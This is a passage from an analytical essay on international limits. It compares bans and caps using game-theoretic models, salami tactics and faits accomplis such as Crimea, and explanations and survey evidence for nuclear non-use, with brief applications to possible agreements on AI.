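The other experiment, with 578 people, came closer to testing the mechanism. A player chose either a fair die or one loaded against a partner, who stood to lose 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could then pay to reduce that player's bonus. Others took the partner's place and could pay to leave the game. The size of the possible loss had a larger effect on what people paid to leave than on what they paid to punish (*p* = 0.025), whereas the unfairness of the die affected both. The model predicts this difference, but self-interest could also explain it, since the people who could leave were protecting their own money. The punishers also acted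 alone, so the experiment at most detected a habit that people had brought from situations in which punishment is collective.

A simpler explanation is that people find differences in kind easier to notice, describe and remember. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays a part, but doubt that it can explain choices made carefully when the stakes are high. They cite the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where the United States did not use gas even though some of President Roosevelt's military advisers thought it would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons. But Roosevelt's own dislike of gas, or fear of later retaliation, could also explain that decision.

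Other research on norms is mixed. Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023), in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms*, found in a separate mathematical model that pressure to conform does not hold a continuous norm in place, because even weak preferences determine where behaviour ends up. If two states agreed on 1,000 missiles and both slightly preferred 1,100, the wish to match each other would not keep them at 1,000. But Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, observe that costly customs such as duelling and footbinding are rarely "all-or-nothing" and take many intermediate forms. The two findings may be compatible, since a community can recognise several distinct versions of a custom without enforcing an exact point on a scale.

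### Rules without exceptions

Lie-Panis and colleagues start from a different problem. People sometimes have good reasons for breaking a rule, but others cannot check those reasons. They imagine two roommates, Alice and Bob, who agree that each will clean when it seems to be their turn. If Alice says she is overwhelmed with work, Bob cannot tell whether that is true. If they agree instead that Alice cleans on Sundays and Bob on Thursdays, a missed Sunday is plainly a breach.

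In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Contributing normally lowers a person's payoff by γ, but for some people hardship makes this loss larger than the benefit to everyone else. Observers can see who contributed but can't always tell why someone didn't. Someone who doesn't contribute and has no good reason is mistaken for a hardship case with probability ε. Observers then decide whom to trust, and being trusted is worth *b* (unrelated to the *b* in the table of sanctions).

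Under a flexible rule, observers continue to trust anyone who appears to have an excuse. Skipping without one saves γ now and costs *b* in the next round, but only if the excuse fails, which happens with probability 1 − ε. Using *w* again for the weight on the next round, a person will contribute under normal conditions when

*w* ≥ γ / ([1 − ε]*b*).

Under a rigid rule, observers distrust anyone who fails to contribute, whatever the excuse. The condition becomes

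*w* ≥ γ / *b*.

With γ = 0.5, *b* = 2 and ε = 0.4, a flexible rule requires a *w* of about 0.42, while a rigid rule requires only 0.25. People whose *w* is between the two contribute only when excuses do not count.

Excuses can undermine trust altogether. Suppose 100 people have values of *w* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 of them face hardship. In the main example from Lie-Panis and colleagues, trusting someone means giving up 1 and getting back 2 if that person reciprocates, so trust is worthwhile only if at least half of those trusted reciprocate. People reciprocate if their *w* is at least 0.5. Under the flexible rule, about 33 people would have an apparently valid excuse: the 20 who faced hardship and about 13 who were pretending. Only 10 of the 33 would reciprocate, so observers would stop accepting excuses and the flexible rule would collapse. Under the rigid rule, about 67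 people would contribute and 47 of them would reciprocate, which is enough for the rule to last.

A rigid rule can be wasteful because it allows no excuses. In the same example, a person who contributes under hardship loses 2 and gives others only 0.75, yet about seven people would do so to protect their reputations. About three more would be trustworthy but unwilling to lose so much, and others would stop trusting them for no good reason. A rigid ban on military gas likewise makes no allowance for a commander who could show that gas would kill fewer people. Lie-Panis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. A flexible rule avoids the waste where people are patient and excuses are easy to check, but a rigid rule may be the only one that lasts where neither is true.

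The case against exceptions applies to caps as well as bans, so it does not by itself favour bans. Lie-Panis and colleagues include speed limits, which are numerical caps, among their examples of rigid rules. "No more than 1,000 warheads, whatever the circumstances" is also a rigid cap, while "no gas except in retaliation" is a flexible ban. For AI, the argument suggests that a ban on large training runs with an exemption for medical research could be harder to maintain than a cap that applied to everyone, unless inspectors could tell what a training run was for.

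### How far the models fit two rivals

Neither team built its model for two rival states. The witnesses in Hoffman and colleagues' model punish a third party, and each waits for the other to act. A state whose rival has cheated can retaliate alone. If China broke a missile treaty with the United States, the United States could build more missiles without waiting for other countries to act. Taken at face value, the model supports bans when enforcement needs a coalition, as with trade sanctions, but gives little reason to doubt a cap that each rival enforces by itself.

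But a similar coordination problem can arise between the rivals. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which mutual restraint paid each state 3 per round, and suppose that *w* is 0.8. Each state chooses between restraint, which it will abandon if the other races, and racing from now on. The total payoffs to one state are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
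| **Hold back** | 15 | 4 |
| **Race** | 9 | 5 |

Each state wants to race only if the other is about to, so racing here has the same structure as sanctioning in the witness model. The risk threshold is (15 − 9)/(5 − 4 + 15 − 9), or about 0.86. If one state estimates that the other is barely over a cap, it will be far less than 86 per cent sure that restraint has ended, and it will let the excess pass. Its rival can expect this and go a little further, which allows salami tactics, or advancing in steps too small to be worth a response. With *w* at 0.55, the risk threshold falls to about 0.31, and states would abandon restraint even when their estimates were slightly below the cap. The cap would hold at the level the treaty set only if *w* were 0.6. The witness model fits only loosely, because a state knows its own figure and has to guess only what its rival has measured, but both states still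 face uncertainty near the limit.

A ban would also need stronger evidence in this game. The yes-or-no signal with a 5 per cent error rate gave 79 per cent confidence, which is below the 86 per cent required. With the same 20 per cent chance of a breach, the error rate would have to be about 3 per cent or lower.

The details of the excuse model are further from international politics. It has many people with reputations, and observers who each decide once whom to trust, whereas two great powers deal with each other repeatedly and cannot switch to a more reliable partner. Lie-Panis and colleagues say their assumptions are meant to isolate one problem and do not match any particular real interaction. Still, the effect of excuses carries over to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If an excuse spares a state that cheats for one round from retaliation with probability ε, restraint is worthwhile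 when *w* is at least 1/(2 − ε). That threshold is 0.5 if no excuse works and about 0.63 if 40 per cent do.

Refusing all excuses is more dangerous for states than for the people in the model, because inspectors can mistake compliance for a violation, while the model's observers never mistake a contributor for someone who skipped. If an agreement ended at the first alarm and each year brought a 5 per cent chance of a false one, it would last 20 years on average even if both sides always complied. At 1 per cent, it would last 100 years. Rivals can safely adopt a rule without exceptions only if they have some way to check an alarm before acting on it.

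## How do states get around a line without openly crossing it?

States usually get around a line by advancing in small steps, redefining what counts as a breach, acting through others, or hiding what they do. A total ban makes small steps harder because even the first one breaks it, but it does much less to prevent the other three methods. Governments that defend a line also have to decide whether to say exactly where it is, since a precise line can suggest that everything short of it is allowed.

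### Small steps

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child who is told to stay out of the water and sits on the bank with both feet in it. If the parent lets that pass, the child stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper, until the parent is shouting not to swim too far out. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have got his rivals to cut away their own party slice by slice.

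A state can cross a line in a way that it can pass off as a mistake. For example, it might fly a plane over a rival's border and blame a navigation error if the rival objects. If nobody objects, it sends more planes and treats the first flight as a precedent.

Suppose a defender would lose 10, in money, lives or risk of war, by responding to its rival, and loses 2 with each step the rival takes. Responding to any single step would mean losing 10 to prevent a loss of 2, so the defender doesn't respond. It faces the same choice at the next step, because it cannot recover what it has already lost. After ten steps it has lost 20, twice what it would have lost by responding.

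Responding makes sense if it stops the whole series. Let *s* be the chance that letting the first step pass will bring the other nine. Doing nothing then costs the defender 2 + 18*s* on average, and responding is better when

*s* > (10 − 2) / 18 ≈ 0.44.

A clear line raises *s*. If a government has said "no troops across this river" and lets one company of soldiers cross, nothing distinguishes the second company from the first, and its rival can conclude that the river no longer matters. The defender therefore counts the later steps along with the first, and compares the 10 with 20 instead of 2. The rival can make the same comparison, which gives it a reason to stay on its own side.

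The defender might prefer to let four steps pass and respond to the fifth, when it would still stand to lose 12 over the six remaining steps. But it would have to convince its rival that the fifth step was different from the fourth. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then fighting for Texas. The Soviets could complain of a broken promise, he wrote, because by giving up California the United States had practically told them they could have Texas. Waiting also risks missing the moment, because from the sixth step on, the defender would lose at least as much by responding as by letting the remaining steps pass.

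These sums assume that one response ends the series. If the rival can retreat, wait a month and try again, the defender may lose 10 many times over. A defender who loses less than 2 by responding can answer every step and hardly needs a clear line. Schelling gives an example of such a response from June 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman got them out without sending soldiers. He told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army could not do without them, so it withdrew.

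### Faits accomplis

A state can also use a fait accompli, which means seizing a limited gain in one move, without permission, and betting that its rival will accept the loss rather than escalate. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains it with a robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, or threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over. The fait accompli is a third option, in which the robber grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't fight an armed robber to get it back.

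Before the seizure, the defender only has to threaten a response, but afterwards it has to start a fight or accept the loss. Schelling called a threat meant to make a rival do something "compellence", and thought it harder than deterrence because it needs a deadline and a clear statement of how far the rival must retreat. In an introduction to the 2020 edition of his book, Anne-Marie Slaughter applied this to the artificial islands China has built in the South China Sea. She argued that American naval patrols could never make China stop building, and that probably only a blockade could.

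States often seize territory by fait accompli. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman, 2017) counted 112 such cases between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 in which a public threat made a state hand territory over. The count omits private threats, so the true gap may be smaller. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, uses data on 175 attempted conquests up to 2024 and finds the fait accompli has become the main method of conquest.

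Most of these seizures do not start wars. *By Fait Accompli* (Hakse 2019) cites Altman's count of 88 land grabs from 1918 to 2007, of which 27 led to war. Altman also counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36 cases. This record is discouraging for any limit that relies on a coalition to punish violators.

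*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) argues that states look for grey areas in their rivals' red lines, the limits those rivals have threatened to defend. Two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a place where the border was unclear or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. This figure alone does not show that grey areas make seizure more likely, because many disputed places may have grey areas and never be seized. But Altman also finds that land grabs in grey areas are more likely to succeed without a war.

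A line can have a gap because it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

| Weakness | How a rival can exploit it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | It goes slightly over, where nothing important changes | 1,010 warheads under a limit of 1,000 |
| Imprecise | It reads the rule in its own favour | A cyberattack on a NATO member, which may or may not be an "armed attack" under the alliance's treaty |
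| Incomplete | It reaches the same goal by a route the rule does not cover | A blockade of a city that its defenders have promised to protect from invasion |
| Unverifiable | It denies that it did anything | Soldiers who wear no national insignia |

A ban on a kind of weapon is less likely to be arbitrary than a cap, but it can easily have any of the other weaknesses.

The Berlin blockade of 1948 to 1949, one of Altman's two case studies, shows how both sides can exploit gaps in an incomplete line. The Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without attacking the Western troops there. The Western powers flew in supplies instead of sending an armed convoy. To stop the flights, the Soviets would have had to attack openly by shooting down aircraft. They eventually lifted the blockade.

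### Crimea and the Donbas

Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 is a more recent example. Russia had drawn a clear line in 1994 by promising to respect Ukraine's borders. But it kept troops in Crimea under a lease on the naval base at Sevastopol, so the presence of Russian soldiers was not in itself a breach.

On 27 February, soldiers without insignia began to occupy Crimea. According to Hakse, they surrounded Ukrainian troops, blockaded the naval base and the airport, and took over government buildings, while local separatists made the operation look like a popular uprising. Russia annexed Crimea in March. President Putin acknowledged in April that Russian servicemen had taken part, so the disguise had to last only a few weeks. According to the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million people and nearly all of its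 navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty.

Russia tried something similar that April in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. This time Ukrainian militias and volunteers fought back. When the separatists seemed likely to lose, Russia sent hundreds of its own soldiers across the border. By 2019, the war had killed more than 13,000 people.

Russia took Crimea almost without violence but had to fight in the Donbas. Disguise alone cannot explain this, because Russia used deniable forces and local allies in both places. The main difference was that Ukrainians resisted in the Donbas. Ukraine's government had been in office for only days when the occupation of Crimea began, and by April it was better able to respond. Losing Crimea after letting a first step pass had probably also raised its estimate of the chance that one step would lead to more (*s* in the earlier example).

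### Closing the gaps

Defenders can counter small steps with a response easy enough to use every time, or with a rule that makes the first step a breach. Altman often prefers a tripwire, a small force that an attacker cannot get past without killing some of its members, such as the Western garrisons in West Berlin. He warns that deploying one can provoke the rival.

A state can redefine a line by admitting the act but claiming that the rule does not cover it. *Credible Commitments* imagines a gradual Soviet takeover of Berlin in which each move comes with an innocent explanation, and the West keeps wondering whether it counts as an invasion yet. States can make similar arguments about a ban on chemical weapons, because some chemicals, such as chlorine and riot-control agents, have lawful uses. Defenders can also weaken a line by redefining it. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a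 Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) argued that the United States, Israel and others had damaged their credibility by repeatedly moving their red lines on Iran's nuclear programme. David Manheim raised the same worry about AI in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. He compared unenforced red lines to a sign in a shrinking reservoir that forbids drinking below a certain level, and that officials lower whenever the water reaches it. To prevent redefinition, the parties can agree in advance on definitions and on who will judge disputed cases.

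A state can get around a line by letting an ally, a militia or a company do what the state itself has promised not to do. Schelling mentions the "volunteers" whom Communist countries sent to foreign conflicts in place of regular troops. An agreement can counter this by holding each state responsible for any group it arms or directs, and for companies on its territory.

A state can secretly cross even a perfectly clear line. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union, which was already secretly shipping offensive missiles to Cuba, not to put them there. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October, before the Soviets had finished them. To counter concealment, states need verification that can find a breach before it is complete.

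### The case for a vague line

Some strategists think a defender should not say exactly where its line is, because a rival would then learn what it can do without being punished. The Hill's *Guidelines for laying down red lines* warns that a very specific red line can send adversaries an unintended signal. In January 1950, for example, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June. Critics said Acheson had invited the attack, although historians disagree about how much the speech mattered.

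The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to build a nuclear weapon but lets them enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a country can reach the threshold of having a weapon without openly breaking the treaty. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes this threshold as a growing challenge for governments.

Schelling saw some value in unpredictability. He suggested that a country that cannot defend every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it does not need to. He compared this to placing a few booby traps at random where a reliable tripwire is impossible.

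The earlier numbers show why this could work. A rival gains 2 from each step the defender lets pass and loses 10 from each step the defender responds to. If *h* is the chance of a response, a step is worth 2(1 − *h*) − 10*h* to the rival, which is negative when *h* is above 1/6. A defender that responded at random to slightly more than one step in six could therefore deter its rival, and would then lose nothing. If the rival kept going anyway, the defender would lose at least 3.33 per step on average, compared with 2 if it let every step pass.

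But the threat works only if the rival believes it, and the defender will be tempted not to carry it out, because each response loses the defender 10 and saves only 2 at the time. If the rival underestimates *h* and takes ten steps, the chance of at least one response is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 per cent. A vague line can therefore deter a cautious rival at little loss to the defender and still lead to a conflict with an overconfident one.

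Russia's recent experience also suggests that a vague line can wear away. In April 2021, Putin said of Russia's red line, "Where it will be drawn, we will decide ourselves in each specific case" (Wittner, *Whose Red Lines?*). After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Western countries gradually supplied Ukraine with tanks, F-16 aircraft and longer-range missiles. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, notes that these countries crossed many perceived Russian red lines without a nuclear response. Vagueness may still have had some effect, because Western governments sent these weapons slowly and did not send troops to fight.

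Vague limits are less suitable for reciprocal restraint, because each side needs to know how to comply. Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" deters someone only if they also believe that stopping will keep them safe. A state that does not know where the limit is cannot be sure that it is safe, and may cross the limit by accident.

Governments can avoid much of this problem by being clear about the limit and vague about the response. For example, they might agree that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon without announcing what they would do if the other side broke the rule. A clear limit still needs a believable response behind it. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) point out that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they do not think governments should stop drawing them.

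## Is nuclear non-use explained by self-interest or by moral norms?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Self-interest and moral norms have probably both contributed, and their effects cannot be cleanly separated in the historical record. Survey experiments suggest that people dislike nuclear weapons as a category, but that many would accept a nuclear strike if it saved their own country's soldiers. The answer matters for new limits because governments can change each other's incentives more easily than they can create moral revulsion.

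### How the tradition formed

In 1950, when the Korean War was going badly for the United States, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use nuclear weapons. Truman did not use them in Korea, although American troops had to retreat twice that year. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) did not recall the chance to build a tradition of non-use weighing much with the American government or public at the time.

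President Eisenhower's administration wanted to be free of the limit on using nuclear weapons. In February 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States should "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In October he said the country must somehow remove the "taboo" on their use. A few weeks later, Eisenhower approved a policy document that described nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions. In March 1955, during a crisis with China over the island of Quemoy, he said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Schelling regarded this as more an exhortation than a policy.

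Dulles had an earlier opportunity in 1954, when Vietnamese forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu and American officials discussed using three small atomic bombs to save it. McGeorge Bundy, who later became national security adviser and wrote a history of these decisions, suggested that Dulles also hoped to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. If so, Dulles was considering salami tactics against a limit his own government was keeping.

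By 1964, the official view had reversed. In September, President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that using one after "19 peril-filled years" would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling noticed that Johnson was treating those years as an investment. Each further year of non-use gave governments more to lose if one of them used a nuclear weapon.

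Nuclear powers also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands War of 1982. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan in the 1980s without using them. Schelling never read or heard any public discussion of whether the Soviets might use them there, and concluded that the inhibition had become common knowledge.

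The Soviet Union had been acting on this limit for years without admitting it. In the 1960s, it officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war bound to become nuclear. The United States and its allies were also building up conventional forces for a war that might stay non-nuclear. Schelling considered these preparations on both sides to be arms control as real as a signed treaty.

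### The rival explanations

Rationalist explanations start from what a government would gain or lose by using nuclear weapons. The weapons may have little military use, for example against guerrillas scattered through a forest. The enemy or its nuclear-armed ally may retaliate. The government may also fear setting a precedent. The political scientist T. V. Paul describes non-use as a tradition that governments keep partly from habit and partly because breaking it would have serious consequences for them.

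Normative explanations attribute non-use to people's beliefs about what is wrong. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a taboo, a prohibition that feels nearly absolute and that people do not weigh case by case. It can restrain leaders through their own consciences or through public opinion at home or abroad. Another normative explanation is civilian immunity, the rule that armies must not target civilians and must keep accidental civilian deaths in proportion to the military aim. This rule would forbid a nuclear strike on a city but might allow a nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea, while a taboo would forbid both.

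Wars between nuclear states and opponents without nuclear weapons are the best historical evidence that norms explain non-use, because fear of retaliation should have been weakest there. But the evidence is not conclusive, because North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese backing, and a government worried about setting a precedent had a self-interested reason to hold back against any opponent.

Dulles's complaints show how the two explanations can overlap. He thought the distinction was false, so his conscience probably did not restrain him. The restraint he still felt must have come from what he expected other people to think. Tannenwald argues that similar worries about public reaction kept Eisenhower from using nuclear weapons in Korea. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024) quotes other American leaders who expected a backlash, including General Matthew Ridgway, who feared that nuclear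 use would leave the United States "quite possibly, friendless and isolated in a hostile world". A leader who holds back for this reason is acting from self-interest, but would have nothing to fear if nobody else objected on moral grounds.

### Small and precise weapons

New weapons can help separate the explanations, which disagree about what such weapons will change. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, compare them using precisely guided, low-yield nuclear weapons. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, explodes with the force of 300,000 tons of TNT, and about half of these missiles would land within 120 to 200 metres of their targets. The B61-12 bomb can be set to explode with the force of 300 to 50,000 tons, and about half of these bombs may land within less than five metres of their targets.

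The distance at which a blast destroys a given target grows roughly with the cube root of the blast's power, so a weapon that lands twice as close can do the same damage with an eighth of the power. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. The estimate assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which reduces fallout.

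Whether such weapons make nuclear use more likely depends on why governments have refrained from it. Goddard and Larkin distinguish five mechanisms, two rationalist (cost and credibility) and three normative.

| Why governments hold back | Likely effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost: nuclear war would be too destructive | Use becomes more likely, because a small strike may bring only a small reply |
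| Credibility: an attacker believes that its victim would reply | Use becomes less likely, because a small reply is easier to believe |
| Taboo: any nuclear use is wrong | No change |
| Civilian immunity: nuclear weapons kill too many civilians | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
| Contestation: people argue about which norm should apply | Use becomes more or less likely, depending on who wins the argument |

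The threat of retaliation deters an attacker when the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the gain from attacking. Suppose the gain is 10. If retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, a loss of 1,000, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. If retaliation would be one small weapon, a loss of 40, the chance must be above 25 per cent.

Small nuclear weapons therefore reduce the loss an attacker would suffer from retaliation, but may make retaliation more likely. An attacker that saw a 2 per cent chance of large-scale retaliation would expect to lose 20. If it instead saw a 60 per cent chance of small-scale retaliation, it would expect to lose 24, so small weapons would strengthen deterrence slightly. If it saw only a 20 per cent chance of small-scale retaliation, it would expect to lose 8 and would attack.

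In 2018, Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis said that the United States needed to be able to respond in kind to a limited nuclear attack. General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, had earlier speculated that precision might make nuclear weapons more usable. Very precise weapons could also tempt a state to try to destroy all of its rival's missiles at once, and tempt the rival to launch those missiles before losing them.

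Contestation, unlike the other mechanisms, treats a norm as something people argue over rather than a fixed rule. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, condemns nuclear weapons as inhumane and indiscriminate. Goddard and Larkin warn that supporters of precise weapons can use this argument to claim that if nuclear weapons are wrong because they kill indiscriminately, a weapon that kills few civilians may be acceptable. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a similar argument in 1983, after American Catholic bishops had condemned deterrence for relying on "mass slaughter".

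Something similar may have happened with conventional bombing. *Most Humane of All Weapons* (2023), also by Goddard and Larkin, argues that American air forces' commitment to precision bombing came first and strengthened the norm of sparing civilians, not the other way around. If the same happened with nuclear weapons, people might come to care more about whether a weapon was precise than whether it was nuclear. Precision is a matter of degree, so rivals would find a line based on it much harder to keep.

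By about 1960, the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but governments have so far continued to treat even these as nuclear weapons rather than conventional ones. Schelling heard two explanations for this. One was that nuclear weapons were simply different, and that anybody who had to ask why would not understand the answer. The other was that an army that used even one small nuclear weapon would find no natural place to stop. Opponents of the low-blast neutron bomb made the same argument.

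A government can accept the focal-point argument for "none" without any moral objection to a small nuclear weapon. The argument predicts the same refusal to make exceptions as a taboo does. Evidence that leaders treated all nuclear weapons alike therefore supports a bright line, but does not show that they held to it for moral reasons.

### What people accept in surveys

Researchers have tested these explanations by surveying people about hypothetical crises. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, described a possible strike on al-Qaeda to Americans and varied the chance that nuclear and conventional weapons would succeed. A slight majority preferred the nuclear strike when it had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional strike had 45 per cent. When the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance, well under half preferred the nuclear one. Press and colleagues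 concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cared mainly about military usefulness. Those who opposed using them seemed chiefly to fear that other states would follow the precedent.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave a representative sample of Americans a choice closer to the one Truman faced in 1945. Stanford News (2017) dates the survey to July 2015. In the scenario, Iran started a war by attacking an American warship. The United States could march on Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or try to end the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city.

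Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike to the invasion. In another group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional strike that would kill the same number of people. When the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians, 48 per cent still preferred it. About 59 per cent said they would support the president's decision to launch the nuclear strike, regardless of which death toll they had read, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

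The two strikes that killed 100,000 people differed only in the weapon, so the 11-point gap in support between them roughly measures aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. Multiplying the deaths by 20 reduced support by about 8 points. Both effects are much smaller than a taboo would produce, since a taboo should leave few people willing to choose a nuclear strike at all.

Some respondents had motives besides saving soldiers. War on the Rocks describes a version that added a diplomatic settlement, under which Iran's supreme leader would keep a spiritual role. Forty-one per cent accepted it, but 40 per cent still chose the nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reused the Iran scenario and also found substantial support for nuclear use. It examines several psychological biases that could contribute, including psychic numbing, the tendency for concern not to rise in proportion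 to the number of victims.

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, thought that the form of the question had exaggerated support for the strike. They put the Iran scenario to 2,500 Americans and reported the results in OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*. When people had to lean towards either the strike or the ground war, 57 per cent leaned towards the strike. This fell to 46 per cent when the survey first asked whether attacking civilians was wrong. When people could say freely what they would do as president, 34 per cent supported the strike and nearly half rejected both options, with many of these suggesting withdrawing, negotiating or bombing only military targets.

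This replication concerned the saturation bombing of a city, so it is better evidence about civilian immunity than about nuclear weapons. It does show that changing a few words can change people's answers. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen go further in *Breaking Bad?*, arguing that such surveys can themselves make people less sensitive to the laws of war. Leaving law and ethics out of a question can bias the answers, but asking about ethics first may also bias them by prompting people to give the answer they think the researchers want.

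### Does the kind of weapon matter by itself?

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) compared six kinds of weapon in *Too brutal for war*. In January 2023, they gave 1,046 American adults a scenario in which Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. The United States could bomb a factory that was making weapons for one of Japan's enemies. For each proposed strike, they randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike and chose one from each pair.

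Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect with the others held constant. The table shows how much each change moved approval on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
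| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95% instead of 65% chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Many" instead of "some" deaths | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" instead of "some" deaths | −0.57 |

Changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear lowered approval about five times as much as the better chance of success raised it. The effect for cyber weapons was too small to distinguish from zero. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65 per cent chance, 76 per cent of them chose the non-nuclear strike. Press and colleagues had found people more willing to give up the conventional weapon for a better chance of success.

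Part of the weapon's effect may come from deaths that readers imagined, because words such as "many" leave room for interpretation. A reader might picture far more victims from "a massive amount" in a nuclear strike than in a conventional one. The results give this some support, as the gap in approval between nuclear and conventional strikes was 1.11 points when "some" people would die but 0.70 when "a massive amount" would. Perhaps readers assumed heavy casualties from a nuclear weapon however the survey described them. The gap could also have narrowed because ratings of nuclear strikes were already close to the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall.

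Allison and colleagues also tested whether fear of retaliation explained these preferences. About 87 per cent of respondents expected China to respond to a conventional attack with a significant counterattack, and almost as many expected this after a chemical attack. Respondents were less likely to expect one after a nuclear attack than after a biological attack, although they disliked nuclear weapons more. The researchers conclude that retaliation was a secondary concern. However, they did not ask how destructive a counterattack would be, and people might reasonably fear a nuclear one more than an equally likely conventional one.

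The different scenarios probably account for much of the disagreement with earlier studies. China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike al-Qaeda and Iran. The factory strike would not have saved 20,000 American soldiers, and respondents could compare several alternatives to the nuclear option. The respondents were also volunteers from an online panel, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

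Evidence from Russia raises the same difficulty. In a survey by Smetana and Onderco, Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. Concern about civilian deaths cannot explain this reluctance, so Goddard and Larkin treat it as evidence for a taboo. But the hypothetical war was with NATO, and Schwartz points out that a norm of non-use faces an easy test when the opponent can retaliate.

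Fear of precedent has more consistent support. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, describes a study Sagan and Valentino published in 2025 that gave Americans arguments for and against nuclear use. Most arguments had little effect once people had heard the reply. A warning that American nuclear use would encourage other states to do the same still reduced support, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. This favours Paul's account over Tannenwald's, at least as a description of what persuades the American public today.

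Russia's nuclear threats since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine may have changed these attitudes. *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, presented in June 2026, repeated earlier experiments with 13,200 people in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Its abstract gives no results, so it does not show whether the threats have weakened the norm.

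### From public opinion to leaders' choices

Surveys can show that a taboo is not universal among the public, but they cannot show that it never restrained a president. Respondents bear no responsibility for 100,000 deaths and usually have only a few minutes to think. Answers from 2015 also cannot show what Americans would have accepted in 1953.

Officials may be more cautious than the public about using nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War wargames, in which American officials and experts acted out crises, and found that they worried about retaliation and about a reputation for "warmongering". The comparison with the public is uncertain, because the wargames and the surveys took place decades apart and posed different problems.

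Public opinion can still influence officials. Allison and colleagues cite an experiment in which British members of parliament changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, and another in which public opposition made military officers more reluctant to recommend force. They also cite Smetana and co-authors (2025), who found that public preferences can affect whether policymakers support nuclear use. Sukin and Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, argue that public attitudes and individual leaders affect whether nuclear threats are believable, especially in democracies.

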